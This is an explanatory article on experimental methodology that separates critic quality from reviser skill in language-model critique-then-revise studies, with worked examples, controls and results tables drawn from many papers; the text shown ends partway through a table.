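# Separating critic quality from reviser skill in critique-then-revise experiments

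## What happens in a critique-then-revise experiment, and why does its result mix two skills?

A critique-then-revise experiment tests whether written criticism helps a language model improve an answer. One model writes the answer, a model comments on what is wrong with it, and a model then rewrites the answer given those comments. Researchers score the answer before and after the rewrite and usually credit the improvement to the criticism. They use the design to improve outputs and to rank models by how well they criticise. Its weakness is that the criticism affects the score only through the rewrite, so the score also depends on how well the rewriting model revises.

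### The three roles

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much model size matters at each stage, includes an example in which the task is to plan a morning of meetings in San Francisco, starting from the Castro at 9:00. Ronald is in Chinatown from 9:30 to 11:30 and needs 75 minutes. Nancy is in Nob Hill from 11:15 to 12:00 and needs 30 minutes. A model proposes seeing Ronald from 9:30 to 10:30 and Nancy from 10:50 to 11:20. This plan gives Ronald 60 minutes instead of 75 and starts Nancy's meeting 25 minutes before she is available.

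Two models from the open-weight Qwen3 family then criticise the plan. The smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, identifies only that Ronald's meeting is too short. The larger, with 32 billion, also identifies that Nancy's meeting falls outside her hours. Yang and colleagues rated the smaller model's comment 4 and the larger model's 5 on a five-point scale of critique quality.

Suppose a third model now has to repair the plan. The benchmark gives zero to any plan that breaks a constraint. Given only the small critic's comment, a model that fixes just the error it mentions would extend Ronald's meeting to 10:45, keep the plan's 20-minute gap for travel, and start Nancy's meeting at 11:05. That is still ten minutes too early, so the plan would score zero. A more careful model would look up Nancy's hours while moving her meeting, start it at 11:15, and earn full marks from the same incomplete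 comment, so with this reviser both critiques would lead to the same score.

In symbols, with x for the task and S for the scoring rule:

- the generator writes the initial answer, y₀ = G(x);
- the critic reads the task and the answer and writes the critique, c = C(x, y₀);
- the reviser reads all of this and writes the revision, y₁ = R(x, y₀, c);
- the revision gain is S(y₁) − S(y₀), which researchers usually average over many tasks.

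The gain is S(R(x, y₀, C(x, y₀))) − S(y₀). The critic C affects it only through the reviser R, so the gain never measures the critic alone.

Names for the roles vary between papers; the terms used here are generator, critic and reviser. Yang and colleagues call the reviser the refiner. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) call it the actor in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) call it the student, and the critic the teacher, in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* One model often holds two of the roles. In the experiments of both Kim and Cupiał, the model that wrote the initial answer normally revises it as well.

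### Why researchers grade a critique by the revision

Grading the critique itself would avoid the need for a reviser, but critiques are hard to grade. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, point out that criticism is open-ended and has no single correct answer to compare it with. Two good critiques of the same proof may object to different steps and propose different repairs.

A common shortcut is to grade only the critic's verdict on whether the answer is right or wrong. Tang and colleagues had people read critiques from CriticBench, a benchmark that grades this way. The verdict was correct in 81.3% of cases, but the readers judged 26.0% of all the critiques to be poor despite a correct verdict. That is nearly a third of the critiques the benchmark counts as good. Another 14.6% were good critiques with a wrong verdict. With only two verdicts to choose from, a model can easily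 be right for bad reasons. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in training models to pick the better of two answers, where rewarding a correct pick also reinforces any unreliable critique that came with it.

People who rate critiques by hand can assess more than the verdict, but the ratings then depend on their judgement. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), the raters used a written rubric and did not see who or what had produced each critique, though they could often guess. The ratings were still somewhat subjective.

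A revised answer is often much easier to check than a critique. A sum can be checked against an answer key, and a meeting plan against everyone's hours. Tang and colleagues therefore score a critique by whether the correction that follows it is right. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, use a softer version that also works for dialogue and summaries. They sample five revisions for each critique and have a judge model compare each one with the initial answer in both orders. A preferred revision counts 1, a tie counts one half, and the average is the "critique utility", which they then train critics to increase. This avoids having to decide which critique was better, but the score still depends on the reviser, because it is the chance that this particular reviser, given this critique, produces something the judge prefers.

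Distinguishing the critic's skill from the reviser's matters for supervision because people increasingly need to oversee models whose work they cannot easily check. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, proposed using model-written critiques to help human judges. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, have a weak model criticise a stronger one, which then revises. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing oversight proposals work for research tasks that are hard to supervise. If researchers mistook a strong reviser's skill for the critic's, oversight that relies on the critic would look safer than it is.

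### How two skills end up in one number

Kim and colleagues note that a capable reviser may improve an answer without following the critique, while a valid critique may fail because the reviser cannot carry it out. Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGE*, describe the second problem in image generation, where a critic inspects a picture and an image editor alters it. If the picture is still wrong afterwards, one cannot tell from the overall score whether the critic misread the picture or the editor carried out a sound instruction badly. To guard against the first problem, Jin and colleagues keep a critique as training material only if the revision is correct and the critique also passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

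An invented example shows how badly a result that mixes the two skills can mislead. It has two critics, A and B, and two revisers, one weak and one strong, all working on the same initial answers. The entries are revision gains in percentage points.

| | Weak reviser | Strong reviser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Critic B | 6 | 20 | 13 |
| Average | 4 | 16 | 10 |

B is the better critic with either reviser. Suppose one team tests A with the strong reviser and publishes a gain of 12 points, while another tests B with the weak reviser and publishes a gain of 6. Both measurements are correct, but a reader who compares the two papers will conclude that A is twice as good.

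In statistics, a *main effect* is the effect of one choice averaged over the settings of the other. In the table, switching from critic A to critic B adds 6 points on average, and switching from the weak reviser to the strong one adds 12. The two papers differed in both the critic and the reviser, so A appeared to lead by 6 points even though it was the worse critic, because it gained 12 points from the stronger reviser and lost only 6 from its own critiques.

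An *interaction* is present when the effect of one choice depends on the other. Critic B leads critic A by 4 points under the weak reviser and by 8 under the strong one, whereas it would lead by 6 under both if the two main effects simply added up. The overall average gain is 10 points, with B averaging 3 above it and the strong reviser 6 above it, so adding the effects predicts a gain of 19 when the two are paired. The actual gain is 20, and the extra point is specific to that pair. The interaction here is small, but a large one can reverse the order of the critics from one reviser to the next, so that which critic is better depends on the reviser.

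An experiment is at a *ceiling* when nearly every revision succeeds regardless of the critique, and at a *floor* when nearly every revision fails. Suppose that the initial answers in the table score 60 out of 100, and add a third reviser that can bring almost all of them to full marks unaided. Both critics would then show a gain of about 40, and B's lead would disappear for that reviser. A reviser that introduces one error for each one it fixes would also hide the difference, by leaving both gains near zero. All-or-nothing scoring, as in the meeting plans, makes a floor more likely, because a reviser that corrects one of two errors gets no credit. Equal gains at a ceiling or a floor are therefore poor evidence that two critics are equally good.

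Every gain in the table also includes any improvement the reviser would have made on its own. Careful experimenters therefore add a no-critique control, in which the same reviser revises the same answer without seeing a critique.

### One model in every role

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which set the pattern for much later work, gave all three roles to a single model. The model receives one prompt to write an answer, another to write feedback on it, and a third to rewrite the answer using the feedback. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat up to four times. In the notation above, G, C and R are all the same model, so replacing it changes the generator, critic and reviser together. The design therefore has no separate rows and columns to compare, unlike the invented table.

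Their results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 illustrate the problem. One task was to write a sentence that includes up to 30 given concepts. The loop raised GPT-3.5's score from 28 to 37 and GPT-4's from 15 to 45. GPT-4 may have gained 30 points to GPT-3.5's 9 because it wrote better feedback, because it made better use of feedback, or just because it started lower and had more left to fix. We can't tell from these scores how much of each gain came from the critic and how much from the reviser.

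To learn more than the main scores could show, Madaan and colleagues reran some of the tasks with vague feedback or none. They also read 70 cases from code optimisation and mathematics by hand, half of them successes and half failures. They attributed 33% of the failures to feedback that put the error in the wrong place, 61% to feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix, and only 6% to a rewrite that mishandled good feedback. In 33% of the successes, the feedback was partly wrong but the model repaired the answer anyway. In mathematics the loop gained almost nothing (GPT-4 went from 92.9 to 93.1), which they attributed to missed errors, since in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. These details are useful, but the failure percentages come from only 35 cases in two kinds of task, so the 6% can't be used to estimate how often revisers fail elsewhere.

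RealCritic, a benchmark that grades critiques by the corrections they lead to, also combines the two roles. The model under test writes both the critique and the correction in response to one instruction, so it could score well as a critic by ignoring the flawed solution and solving the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this through the wording of the prompt and a check afterwards. Those measures don't address the opposite case, where a model finds the error but fails to correct it and is therefore scored as a poor critic.

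## How much would the reviser have improved without the critique?

A reviser can raise a score without help from the critic. It may succeed on another attempt, be more knowledgeable than the generator, fix a formatting error that lost marks, or check the answer because it was prompted to. The no-critique control measures the combined gain from these sources, and subtracting it from the full revision gain leaves the critique-specific gain.

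### What else can raise the score

Many experiments ask for a revision only when a checker rejects the answer, so a retry can only help, even without a critique. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving any question on each attempt. If it retries its failures once, it solves 40% of the remaining 60%, and its score rises from 40% to 64%. If it retried every question instead, its expected score would stay at 40%, because it would lose some answers it had right as well as gain some it had wrong.

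In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 graph-colouring problems, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 solved 16% on the first try. A program then checked each answer and prompted GPT-4 for another, up to 15 times, until one was right. In one version the program reported only that the colouring was incorrect, in a second it named one error, and in a third it listed every error. All three versions reached nearly 40%, with no significant difference between them. GPT-4 also reached 40% when it gave 15 separate answers with no feedback and a problem counted as solved if any of them was right.

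The checker mattered far more than the content of the feedback. When GPT-4 judged its own colourings instead, only one of the 100 problems ended with a correct answer. GPT-4 had produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the problems, but never recognised one as correct.

A reviser stronger than the generator can also improve the score by solving the problem again. That gain reflects the difference in ability between the two models and would appear even with a useless critique. Formatting can cause a gain too, because checkers often require the answer in a fixed form, and a model that had the right answer in the wrong form scores only after the rewrite. Cupiał and colleagues report the jump from the first attempt to the second separately because a very large jump may come from formatting.

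The instruction to revise can also have an effect. If the prompt tells the reviser to look for errors, the reviser may write its own critique, at least in its reasoning. A no-critique control can therefore still include some criticism, and comparing against it measures what the critic adds to what the reviser finds on its own.

### From no critique to the real one

Researchers can replace the critique with text that increasingly resembles it. Kim and colleagues did this on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, using Qwen3-8B as both generator and reviser and a critic they had trained for it. The initial answers averaged 72.33, and only the feedback changed between conditions.

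| What the reviser received | Score after revision | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different answer | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| The critique of this answer | 75.11 | +2.78 |

The gain with no critique comes from the second pass and the instruction to revise. The generic critique was the same text for every example and asked for better correctness, clarity, relevance and overall quality. It added almost nothing to that gain, so merely receiving a critique was not what helped.

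For the third condition, Kim and colleagues shuffled the real critiques so that no answer received its own. Shuffling preserves the critic's style, the usual length of its critiques and any advice it gives on every answer. The shuffled critiques did worse than no critique, probably because the reviser tried to follow advice about a different piece of writing. If the critic had only learned good general writing tips, its critiques should have kept part of their value when attached to the wrong answers.

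The reviser gained 2.78 points with the critique and 0.97 without it, so the critique added about 1.8 points and roughly a third of the total gain would have appeared anyway. Subtracting the gain from shuffled critiques instead would give 2.2 points, but this would count the harm done by shuffling as a benefit of the real critique. Shuffled critiques are better for ruling out general advice as an explanation than for measuring the size of the effect. The 1.8 points are unlikely to be noise, since repeated runs in Kim's other WritingBench tests typically differed by about 0.1. However, they come from one reviser with a critic made for it, and the gain varies a great deal between tasks.

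Madaan and colleagues had already found this variation in 2023, using rougher controls. In code optimisation, ChatGPT started at 23.9 and reached 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with a generic request such as to make the code more efficient, and 24.8 with no feedback. The generic request produced more than half of the gain from specific feedback. In rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. The zero suggests that the reviser relied on the feedback for a reminder of the task as well as for identifying errors.

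In Chinese grammar correction, the content of the critique matters a great deal. *CriticGEC* (2026) describes a critic trained for this task, whose full critiques raised the reviser's score on one test set from 19.03 to 46.44. The score, F0.5, penalises wrong corrections more heavily than missed errors. When the critique was only "Incorrect; please try again", the reviser found slightly more errors but also changed much more text that was already right. An untrained critic, which wrote full critiques, made the results worse. The benchmark has its own conventions about what needs correcting, and a reviser can't discover them by trying again. Critiques also helped in the meeting-planning task of *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, where even the smallest critic brought a gain of about 10 points over a matched no-critique baseline.

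A no-critique control can also reverse a conclusion. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), users supplied the criticism and a model revised the answers. A judge model preferred answers revised with the user's feedback to a single-stage baseline, by 51.0% to 37.6%. But it preferred answers revised without the feedback to those revised with it, by 57.3% to 28.9%. With only the first comparison, a reader would have credited the users with an improvement that came from the extra stage. Other comparisons in the paper favoured feedback, so the judge may have overlooked some of what the users wanted.

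A visible effect on the revision also doesn't show that a critique was useful. In *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026), models revised research ideas over two rounds, with either feedback or a content-free request. Feedback moved the ideas further from where they began than the request did, but after correction for multiple tests, it turned them no more towards the work that actually followed.

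### Would more attempts have done as well?

Writing a critique takes a model call that could have been used to generate another answer. Saunders and colleagues addressed this in 2022, in one of the first careful comparisons of revision with and without a critique. Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. They trained models on human examples of two kinds of revision: *conditional refinement*, where the model gets the answer and a critique, and *direct refinement*, where it gets only the answer. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting was a video game, and the revised summary added that the kingdom was in Minecraft.

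The same model played every role. It wrote N critiques of an answer, scored how likely each was to be valid and helpful, and revised the answer using the highest-scoring one (*best-of-N* selection). For direct refinement, the model wrote several revisions and kept the one it rated least likely to contain a flaw. In both cases, it could keep the original answer if it rated that more highly.

In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, revising with a critique (conditional refinement) appeared to beat revising without one (direct refinement), but only when the model chose the best of N critiques. A larger N helped, although the results were noisy. Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of revision, and they were exceptionally bad at revising from a critique when they couldn't keep the original answer. The same model wrote and used the critiques, so either step could be at fault.

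The advantage of critiques also looked smaller when the alternatives received similar resources. Writing eight new answers and choosing the best took roughly the same resources as selecting among critiques, and performed comparably. Writing eight direct refinements and choosing the best seemed to work even better. Some of the selected critiques' apparent benefit may therefore have come from selection, which also works on revisions.

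Six months later, *Constitutional AI* (2022) reported a different pattern with model size. It revised responses to make them less harmful and scored the results with a preference model. Writing a critique first helped small models but made no noticeable difference to large ones. The critiques from a model with 52 billion parameters were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. A large model can perhaps identify what is harmful in a response without a critique, whereas a missing detail in a summary is easier to fix once a critic has named it. The project kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

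Fresh attempts are especially hard to beat when the initial answer is bad. İşcan (2026) found this in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, using small programming models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. He took 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed the visible tests, and gave each condition four more attempts. To succeed, a program had to pass hidden tests as well as the visible ones. The feedback described how the program had failed when run, so the "critic" was a test program, not a model.

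Models that saw only their failed program solved 8 of the 290 cases. Generic bullet points, with the same layout and number of bullets as the real feedback, raised this to 11, and the real facts about the failure raised it to 26. The content clearly mattered in that comparison, although the difference was reversed in a small additional sample. But models that started again without seeing the failed program also solved 26, so the feedback may have only undone the harm of showing a model its own bad code. A critique can therefore improve revision even when the whole procedure is no better than starting again, although the tie does not prove that the two methods are equally good.

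### Revising or re-solving

Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, built a design to measure how much of a gain comes from the reviser's own ability to do the task. One model drafts an answer and another reviews and improves it. Four conditions give four accuracies:

- a₁: the generator answers alone;
- a₂: the reviser sees the question and the generator's draft, and has to find errors and give its own best answer;
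- a₃: the reviser sees only the question and answers it directly;
- a₄: the reviser gets the same prompt as in a₂, but with an empty draft that has the right format and says nothing about the question.

The total gain then splits into three parts:

a₂ − a₁ = (a₃ − a₁) + (a₄ − a₃) + (a₂ − a₄).

Ning and colleagues call the parts re-solving, scaffold and content. Re-solving is the difference between the two models when each works alone. The scaffold effect comes from the review prompt and the shape of a draft. The content effect is the difference between using the real draft and using an empty one. The intermediate terms cancel, so the parts always sum to the total.

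One of their tests used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as generator and Gemini Flash as reviser. GPT-4o-mini got 66 right, or 33.3%. Gemini Flash got 173 right when it reviewed those drafts (87.4%), 178 when it saw only the questions (89.9%) and 179 when it reviewed empty drafts (90.4%). The revision gain is 107 questions, or 54.0 points. Re-solving contributes +56.6, the scaffold +0.5 and the content −3.0. (These sum to 54.1 because of rounding.)

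Gemini Flash's own knowledge is enough to account for the 54-point gain, which could otherwise be mistaken for successful error correction. It did at least as well with empty drafts as with real ones. It was right on four questions only with the real draft and on ten only with the empty one, so the negative content effect is six questions and could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini's drafts were right only a third of the time, not much more often than the arbitrary letter at the end of each empty draft, which would be right about a quarter of the time. The subtraction doesn't prove that Gemini Flash ignored the draft on any particular question.

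The split was very different for programming. The table compares the GPQA result with results on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,054 competitive programming problems. All figures are percentage points.

| Task and models | Total gain | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, GPT-4o-mini then Gemini Flash | +54.0 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini then Gemini Flash | +49.6 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |
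| LiveCodeBench, Gemini Flash Lite then GPT-5-mini | +33.3 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |

Gemini Flash solved 43.1% of the programming problems when asked to solve them, and 86.0% when asked to correct a program that did nothing and contained no hint of a solution. Ning and colleagues suggest that the empty program turned the task into completing a submission, so the reviser took more care to read the input and print the output properly. If so, much of the gain came from fixing input and output formatting. The experiment can't separate the effect of the empty program from that of the review instruction, because a₄ introduces both at once.

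Replacing the empty program with a real draft from a weaker model lowered the score by 7.9 points in one pair and 3.1 in the other, and neither loss is plausibly due to chance. With GPT-5-mini as reviser, the loss was 0.6 points on easy problems and 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues think the reviser kept faulty parts of the draft's structure when it should have started again, which fits İşcan's finding that models did worse after seeing their failed programs.

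Good drafts can help a weaker reviser. With the roles reversed on GPQA, GPT-4o-mini got 57.6% right when it reviewed Gemini Flash's answers and 30.8% when it reviewed empty ones. But Gemini Flash's answers were 89.9% correct before GPT-4o-mini revised them, so revision still made them much worse.

Ning and colleagues varied the draft and had no separate critic; the reviser found the errors and rewrote the answer in the same step. a₂ therefore serves as a no-critique control, and the whole 54-point gain on GPQA arose without a critic. One could add a condition, a₅, in which the reviser sees the real draft and a separate critique. The full gain, a₅ − a₁, would then contain the same three parts plus the critique-specific gain, a₅ − a₂. Generic and shuffled critiques could split that last part further.

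When the total improvement is split into a part from the draft and a part from the critique, the size of each part depends on what the reviser already has. A critique might help a lot if a bad draft has misled the reviser, but not at all if the reviser is working from the question alone. The split therefore measures the effect of adding the draft first and then the critique, and the critique's share may not hold in another pipeline.

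### When the reviser gets ten attempts

Longer exchanges give the reviser more chances to succeed unaided. In their full experiment, Cupiał and colleagues paired thirteen models as critics and revisers. They allowed up to ten attempts at each problem and stopped when a checker accepted the answer. For the no-critique control, they prompted the reviser to revise its previous solution and produce a corrected one. They compared this control with critiques from the reviser itself and from the best critic available for that reviser. They used olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), puzzles about unfamiliar languages (BBEH Linguini) and grid puzzles (ARC-AGI1).

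The table gives average gains from the first attempt to the tenth, in percentage points. The last column is the no-critique gain divided by the best-critic gain.

| Task | No critique | Self-critique | Best critic | Share without a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 56% |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 51% |
| BBEH Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 43% |
| ARC-AGI1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 | 50% |

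About half of the improvement with the best critic would have happened without a critic. The true share may be slightly higher, because Cupiał and colleagues chose each reviser's best critic by its final score on the same problems, and some of those critics probably scored highest by luck. In Codeforces and ARC-AGI1, the critic also received details from the automatic checker, which it could include in its critiques along with its own diagnosis.

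On average, revisers gained only 1.5 to 6.0 points more with self-critique than by trying again without a critique. On Omni-MATH, six of the thirteen revisers improved less with their own critiques than without any.

The share of improvement that needed no critic also varied widely between revisers. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, gained 14.3 points on Omni-MATH without a critique and 15.0 with its best critic, so 95% of its improvement needed no critic. Llama-1B, the smallest, gained 1.0 point on Codeforces without a critique and 20.1 with its best critic, so only 5% of its improvement needed no critic. An experimenter who subtracted one reviser's gain without a critique from another reviser's gain with one could therefore get an estimate of the critic's contribution that is far off.

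Every ARC-AGI1 run begins with an attempt made before any critique, so a reviser should start at about the same score in every condition. But subtracting the gains from the final scores shows that Gemma4-31B started at 10.5% in the no-critique run, 53.3% when it criticised itself, and 53.7% with its best critic. Something other than the critique must have differed between these runs. A formatting problem may have caused the gap, since the task requires the grids in an exact data format.

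This distorts any comparison of final scores. Gemma4-31B ended at 21.5% without a critique and 75.5% with its best critic, but most of that 54-point difference was there from the start. Excluding this reviser lowers the best critic's average lead over no critique on ARC-AGI1 from 15.0 points to about 11.8, and self-critique's lead from 8.7 to about 5.0. The share of the gain that appears without a critique stays near 50%, but only because Gemma4-31B's gains without a critique and with its best critic, 11.0 and 21.8 points, happen to be in about the same ratio as the average.

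## What can be learned by keeping one reviser and changing the critic?

A no-critique control measures what one critic adds for one reviser. Comparing several critics also requires giving them all the same reviser, because otherwise a critic can score higher just by being paired with a better reviser. The fixed-reviser protocol changes only the critic, so any difference in scores too large to be chance comes from the critiques.

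### The protocol

1. Generate the initial answers once and store them, so that every critic works on the same ones.
2. Choose the reviser and fix its prompt, its sampling settings and the number of rounds. Decide in advance what happens when a critic finds no fault: either the answer stands or the reviser works on it anyway.
3. Have each critic write several critiques of every answer.
4. Have the reviser write several revisions from every critique.
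5. Score all the revisions in the same way, without telling any human or model judge which critic was involved.
6. Compare the critics answer by answer, and then average the differences.

With K critiques per answer and M revisions per critique, a critic's score V(C) is the average of S(R(x, y₀, c)) over all answers, critiques and revisions. Measuring gain over the initial score or the no-critique score subtracts the same amount from every critic's V(C), so neither changes the ranking. The no-critique control still matters because even the best critic in a group may be worse than no critic.

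Comparing critics answer by answer removes the variation that comes from some answers being easier to repair than others. The margin of error then depends mainly on the number of different answers, so 25 revisions of one program are less informative than revisions of 25 different programs.

This design ranks critics for one reviser, one set of answers and one prompt. Another reviser might produce a different ranking, particularly if some of the critics were trained for the first one, as Kim and colleagues' were. The score is also not an absolute measure of quality, because a critique that names the right theorem may be all a strong reviser needs but useless to a weak one. Equal scores at a ceiling or a floor don't show whether the critics are equally good.

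Even when the reviser stays the same, a critic can solve the task itself and put the solution in the critique, so that the reviser only has to copy it. Whether this is cheating depends on the experiment's purpose, but researchers testing how well critics explain errors should rule it out or at least measure it.

### Separating the feedback from the repair

In *Demystifying GPT Self-Repair for Code Generation*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) used separate models for feedback and repair on problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges with tests. They knew of no earlier work that had studied the feedback stage in detail. An expanded version added Code Llama, an open-weight programming model, and HumanEval, an easier set of problems.

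The procedure builds a "repair tree". A model writes several programs for a problem, and a computer runs the tests on them. If none passes, a feedback model reads each failed program with its error message and explains what went wrong. The first model then writes one or more repairs from each explanation. The problem counts as solved if any program in the tree passes the tests.

A tree gives the model many chances to succeed, so Olausson and colleagues compared it with independent fresh programs using the same number of generated tokens. With a budget of 7,000 tokens, enough for about 45 fresh programs, GPT-4 solved 71% of problems by repairing its own work and 66% by writing fresh programs. GPT-3.5 never did better by repairing its own programs than by writing new ones, but when GPT-4 supplied the explanations, it solved 54%, against 50% with fresh programs. This baseline tests whether repair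 solves more problems than fresh attempts with the same number of tokens. It isn't a no-critique control, because a model writing a fresh program doesn't see the failed one.

The share of individual repairs that passed the tests gives a more direct comparison of critics.

| Reviser | Critic | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | Code Llama | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Code Llama | GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 2.2% |
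| Code Llama | GPT-4 | 39.3% | not run |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 22.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | not run | 11.5% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 49.6% | 10.8% |

The pass rate at least doubled whenever a stronger model's explanations replaced the reviser's own. On HumanEval, Code Llama repaired more than four times as many programs with GPT-4's explanations as with its own, so it did poorly at self-repair largely because its criticism was poor.

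Moving from self-repair to an outside critic changed more than the critic. A model criticising its own program wrote the explanation and the repair in a single response, whereas an outside critic required two steps and different prompts. The best comparison is between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as critics for Code Llama, since both were outside critics. The pass rate was 20.1% with GPT-3.5 and 39.3% with GPT-4.

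Comparisons between revisers are less reliable. On APPS, GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's explanations had a slightly higher pass rate than GPT-4 alone, but this doesn't show that GPT-3.5 is the better reviser, because each model was repairing its own failures and GPT-4's probably came from harder problems. Olausson and colleagues point out that a weaker model's programs may also be harder to repair, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. On the hardest APPS problems, GPT-4 alone had the higher pass rate, at 8.6% compared with 3.3% for GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's explanations.

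The experiment with human critics held more variables constant. It used 40 failed GPT-4 programs, two for each of 20 problems. Each program received four explanations, two from GPT-4 and two from a pool of 16 human participants, nearly all graduate students. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from every explanation. The repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when based on GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% of the time when based on human ones.

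GPT-4 revised the same failed programs throughout, so the 19-point difference came from the explanations. The participants saw two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, so the experiment compares GPT-4 with people assisted by GPT-4. They seldom gave the solution away, since only 2 of their 80 explanations contained more than a single line of code or pseudocode. Their main advantage was probably accuracy. Olausson and colleagues found 7 of the 80 human explanations obviously wrong, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80.

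In the published counts, human explanations led to more passing repairs than GPT-4's on 20 of the 40 programs, and GPT-4's led to more on 5. The two tied on the other 15, including 9 that no repair fixed. The human lead therefore came from many programs rather than a few unusual ones.

The same counts can be used to decide how many critiques and revisions to sample. For 134 of the 160 explanations, nearly all of the 25 repairs had the same result, pass or fail, with at most two exceptions. But two explanations from the same source could differ completely. For one program, GPT-4 wrote one explanation that led to no passing repairs and another that led to 25, and the human participants' explanations for that program had the same range.

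In statistical terms, let σ²_c be the variance between critiques of the same answer and σ²_r the variance between revisions from the same critique. The variance of a critic's average score on that answer is then

σ²_c / K + σ²_r / (K × M).

Sampling more revisions per critique (a larger M) shrinks only the second term. In this experiment the first term was much larger, so it would have been better to collect more critiques and sample fewer revisions for each. An experiment with only one critique per answer could rank two critics wrongly no matter how many revisions it sampled.

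### Adding errors to correct feedback

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as critic makes the critiques more accurate, but it also changes their length, style and level of detail, any of which could affect the reviser. *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by starting with correct feedback and replacing a chosen share of it with errors.

One of Paul and colleagues' tasks was to turn a short word problem into an equation. The feedback came from templates, such as a statement that the operator in the first step is incorrect. An oracle critic, which had access to the correct equation, always gave the right message. The researchers then gave each message a probability ε of being replaced by a random one, so the feedback ranged from all correct at ε = 0 to all random at ε = 1. The reviser was a language model with 220 million parameters, which they had trained on the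 oracle's feedback.

The reviser did best with the pure oracle. With 25% noise it did worse than with an ordinary critic that Paul and colleagues had trained for the task, and with more than 50% the feedback did serious harm. Adding noise is a cleaner test than swapping models because the noisy messages have the same form and vocabulary as the correct ones, so the fall in the score must come from their content. It also gives a curve of the reviser's performance as feedback gets steadily worse, whereas a swap gives only two points. Kim and colleagues' shuffled critiques are similar to the far end of this curve, where none of the feedback fits the answer.

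The size of the gap between the oracle and the trained critic is harder to interpret. The reviser got 66.0% of equations right with the oracle, 47.2% with the trained critic and 39.8% with no critic. But it had three rounds of feedback from the oracle and only one from the trained critic, so some of the 18.8-point gap may come from the extra rounds.

Random errors may also be worse than the errors real critics make. The trained critic was more useful than an oracle with 25% noise, even though it gave exactly the right message only 69.5% of the time in a separate test. The two error rates come from different samples, and the number of rounds may also have affected the result. Still, a trained critic that names the wrong number in the right equation is probably less misleading than a random message. If so, the share of correct critiques isn't enough to predict how useful a critic will be.

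The curve also depends on the reviser. This one had learned from perfect feedback and relied on whatever feedback it received. When Paul and colleagues instead trained it with more than 75% noise, it learned to ignore feedback and did equally well with the oracle and the trained critic, so a test using that reviser would not have distinguished a perfect critic from a mediocre one.

### Which model should do the revising?

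Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, used GPT-4 as the reviser to check MetaCritique, a new way of grading critiques. MetaCritique splits a critique into single claims and calculates its precision, the share of those claims that are true, and its recall, the share of the points in a reference critique that the critique covers. The grade is the harmonic mean of the two, 2pr / (p + r).

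For each of 100 flawed answers, Sun and colleagues took two critiques written by language models and had GPT-4 revise the answer from each. GPT-4 and human judges then compared the revisions. The critique with the higher MetaCritique grade led to the better revision more often. GPT-4 made both revisions from the same answer, so its general skill at revising gave neither critique an advantage. But GPT-4 also wrote the reference critiques used in grading, so a critique that resembled GPT-4's own could earn a high grade and also be particularly easy for GPT-4 to use. The human judges guard against GPT-4 preferring certain revisions, but they can't correct for the effect of this resemblance.

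Yu and colleagues used a method called RCO to train critics to increase the critique utility described earlier, then tested them with five revisers. Four of the revisers were also used in training, and the fifth, LLaMA-3-70B, was not. In the test, each reviser wrote one revision per critique, and GPT-4 judged whether it was better than the initial answer. The table gives the average critique utility for the five RCO critics, multiplied by 100, with one column per reviser. A score of 50 means the revisions were no better than the initial answers. In the first row, the reviser revised its own answer without a critique.

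| Critic trained from | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no critique) | 58.7 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 87.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.0 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 92.1 |
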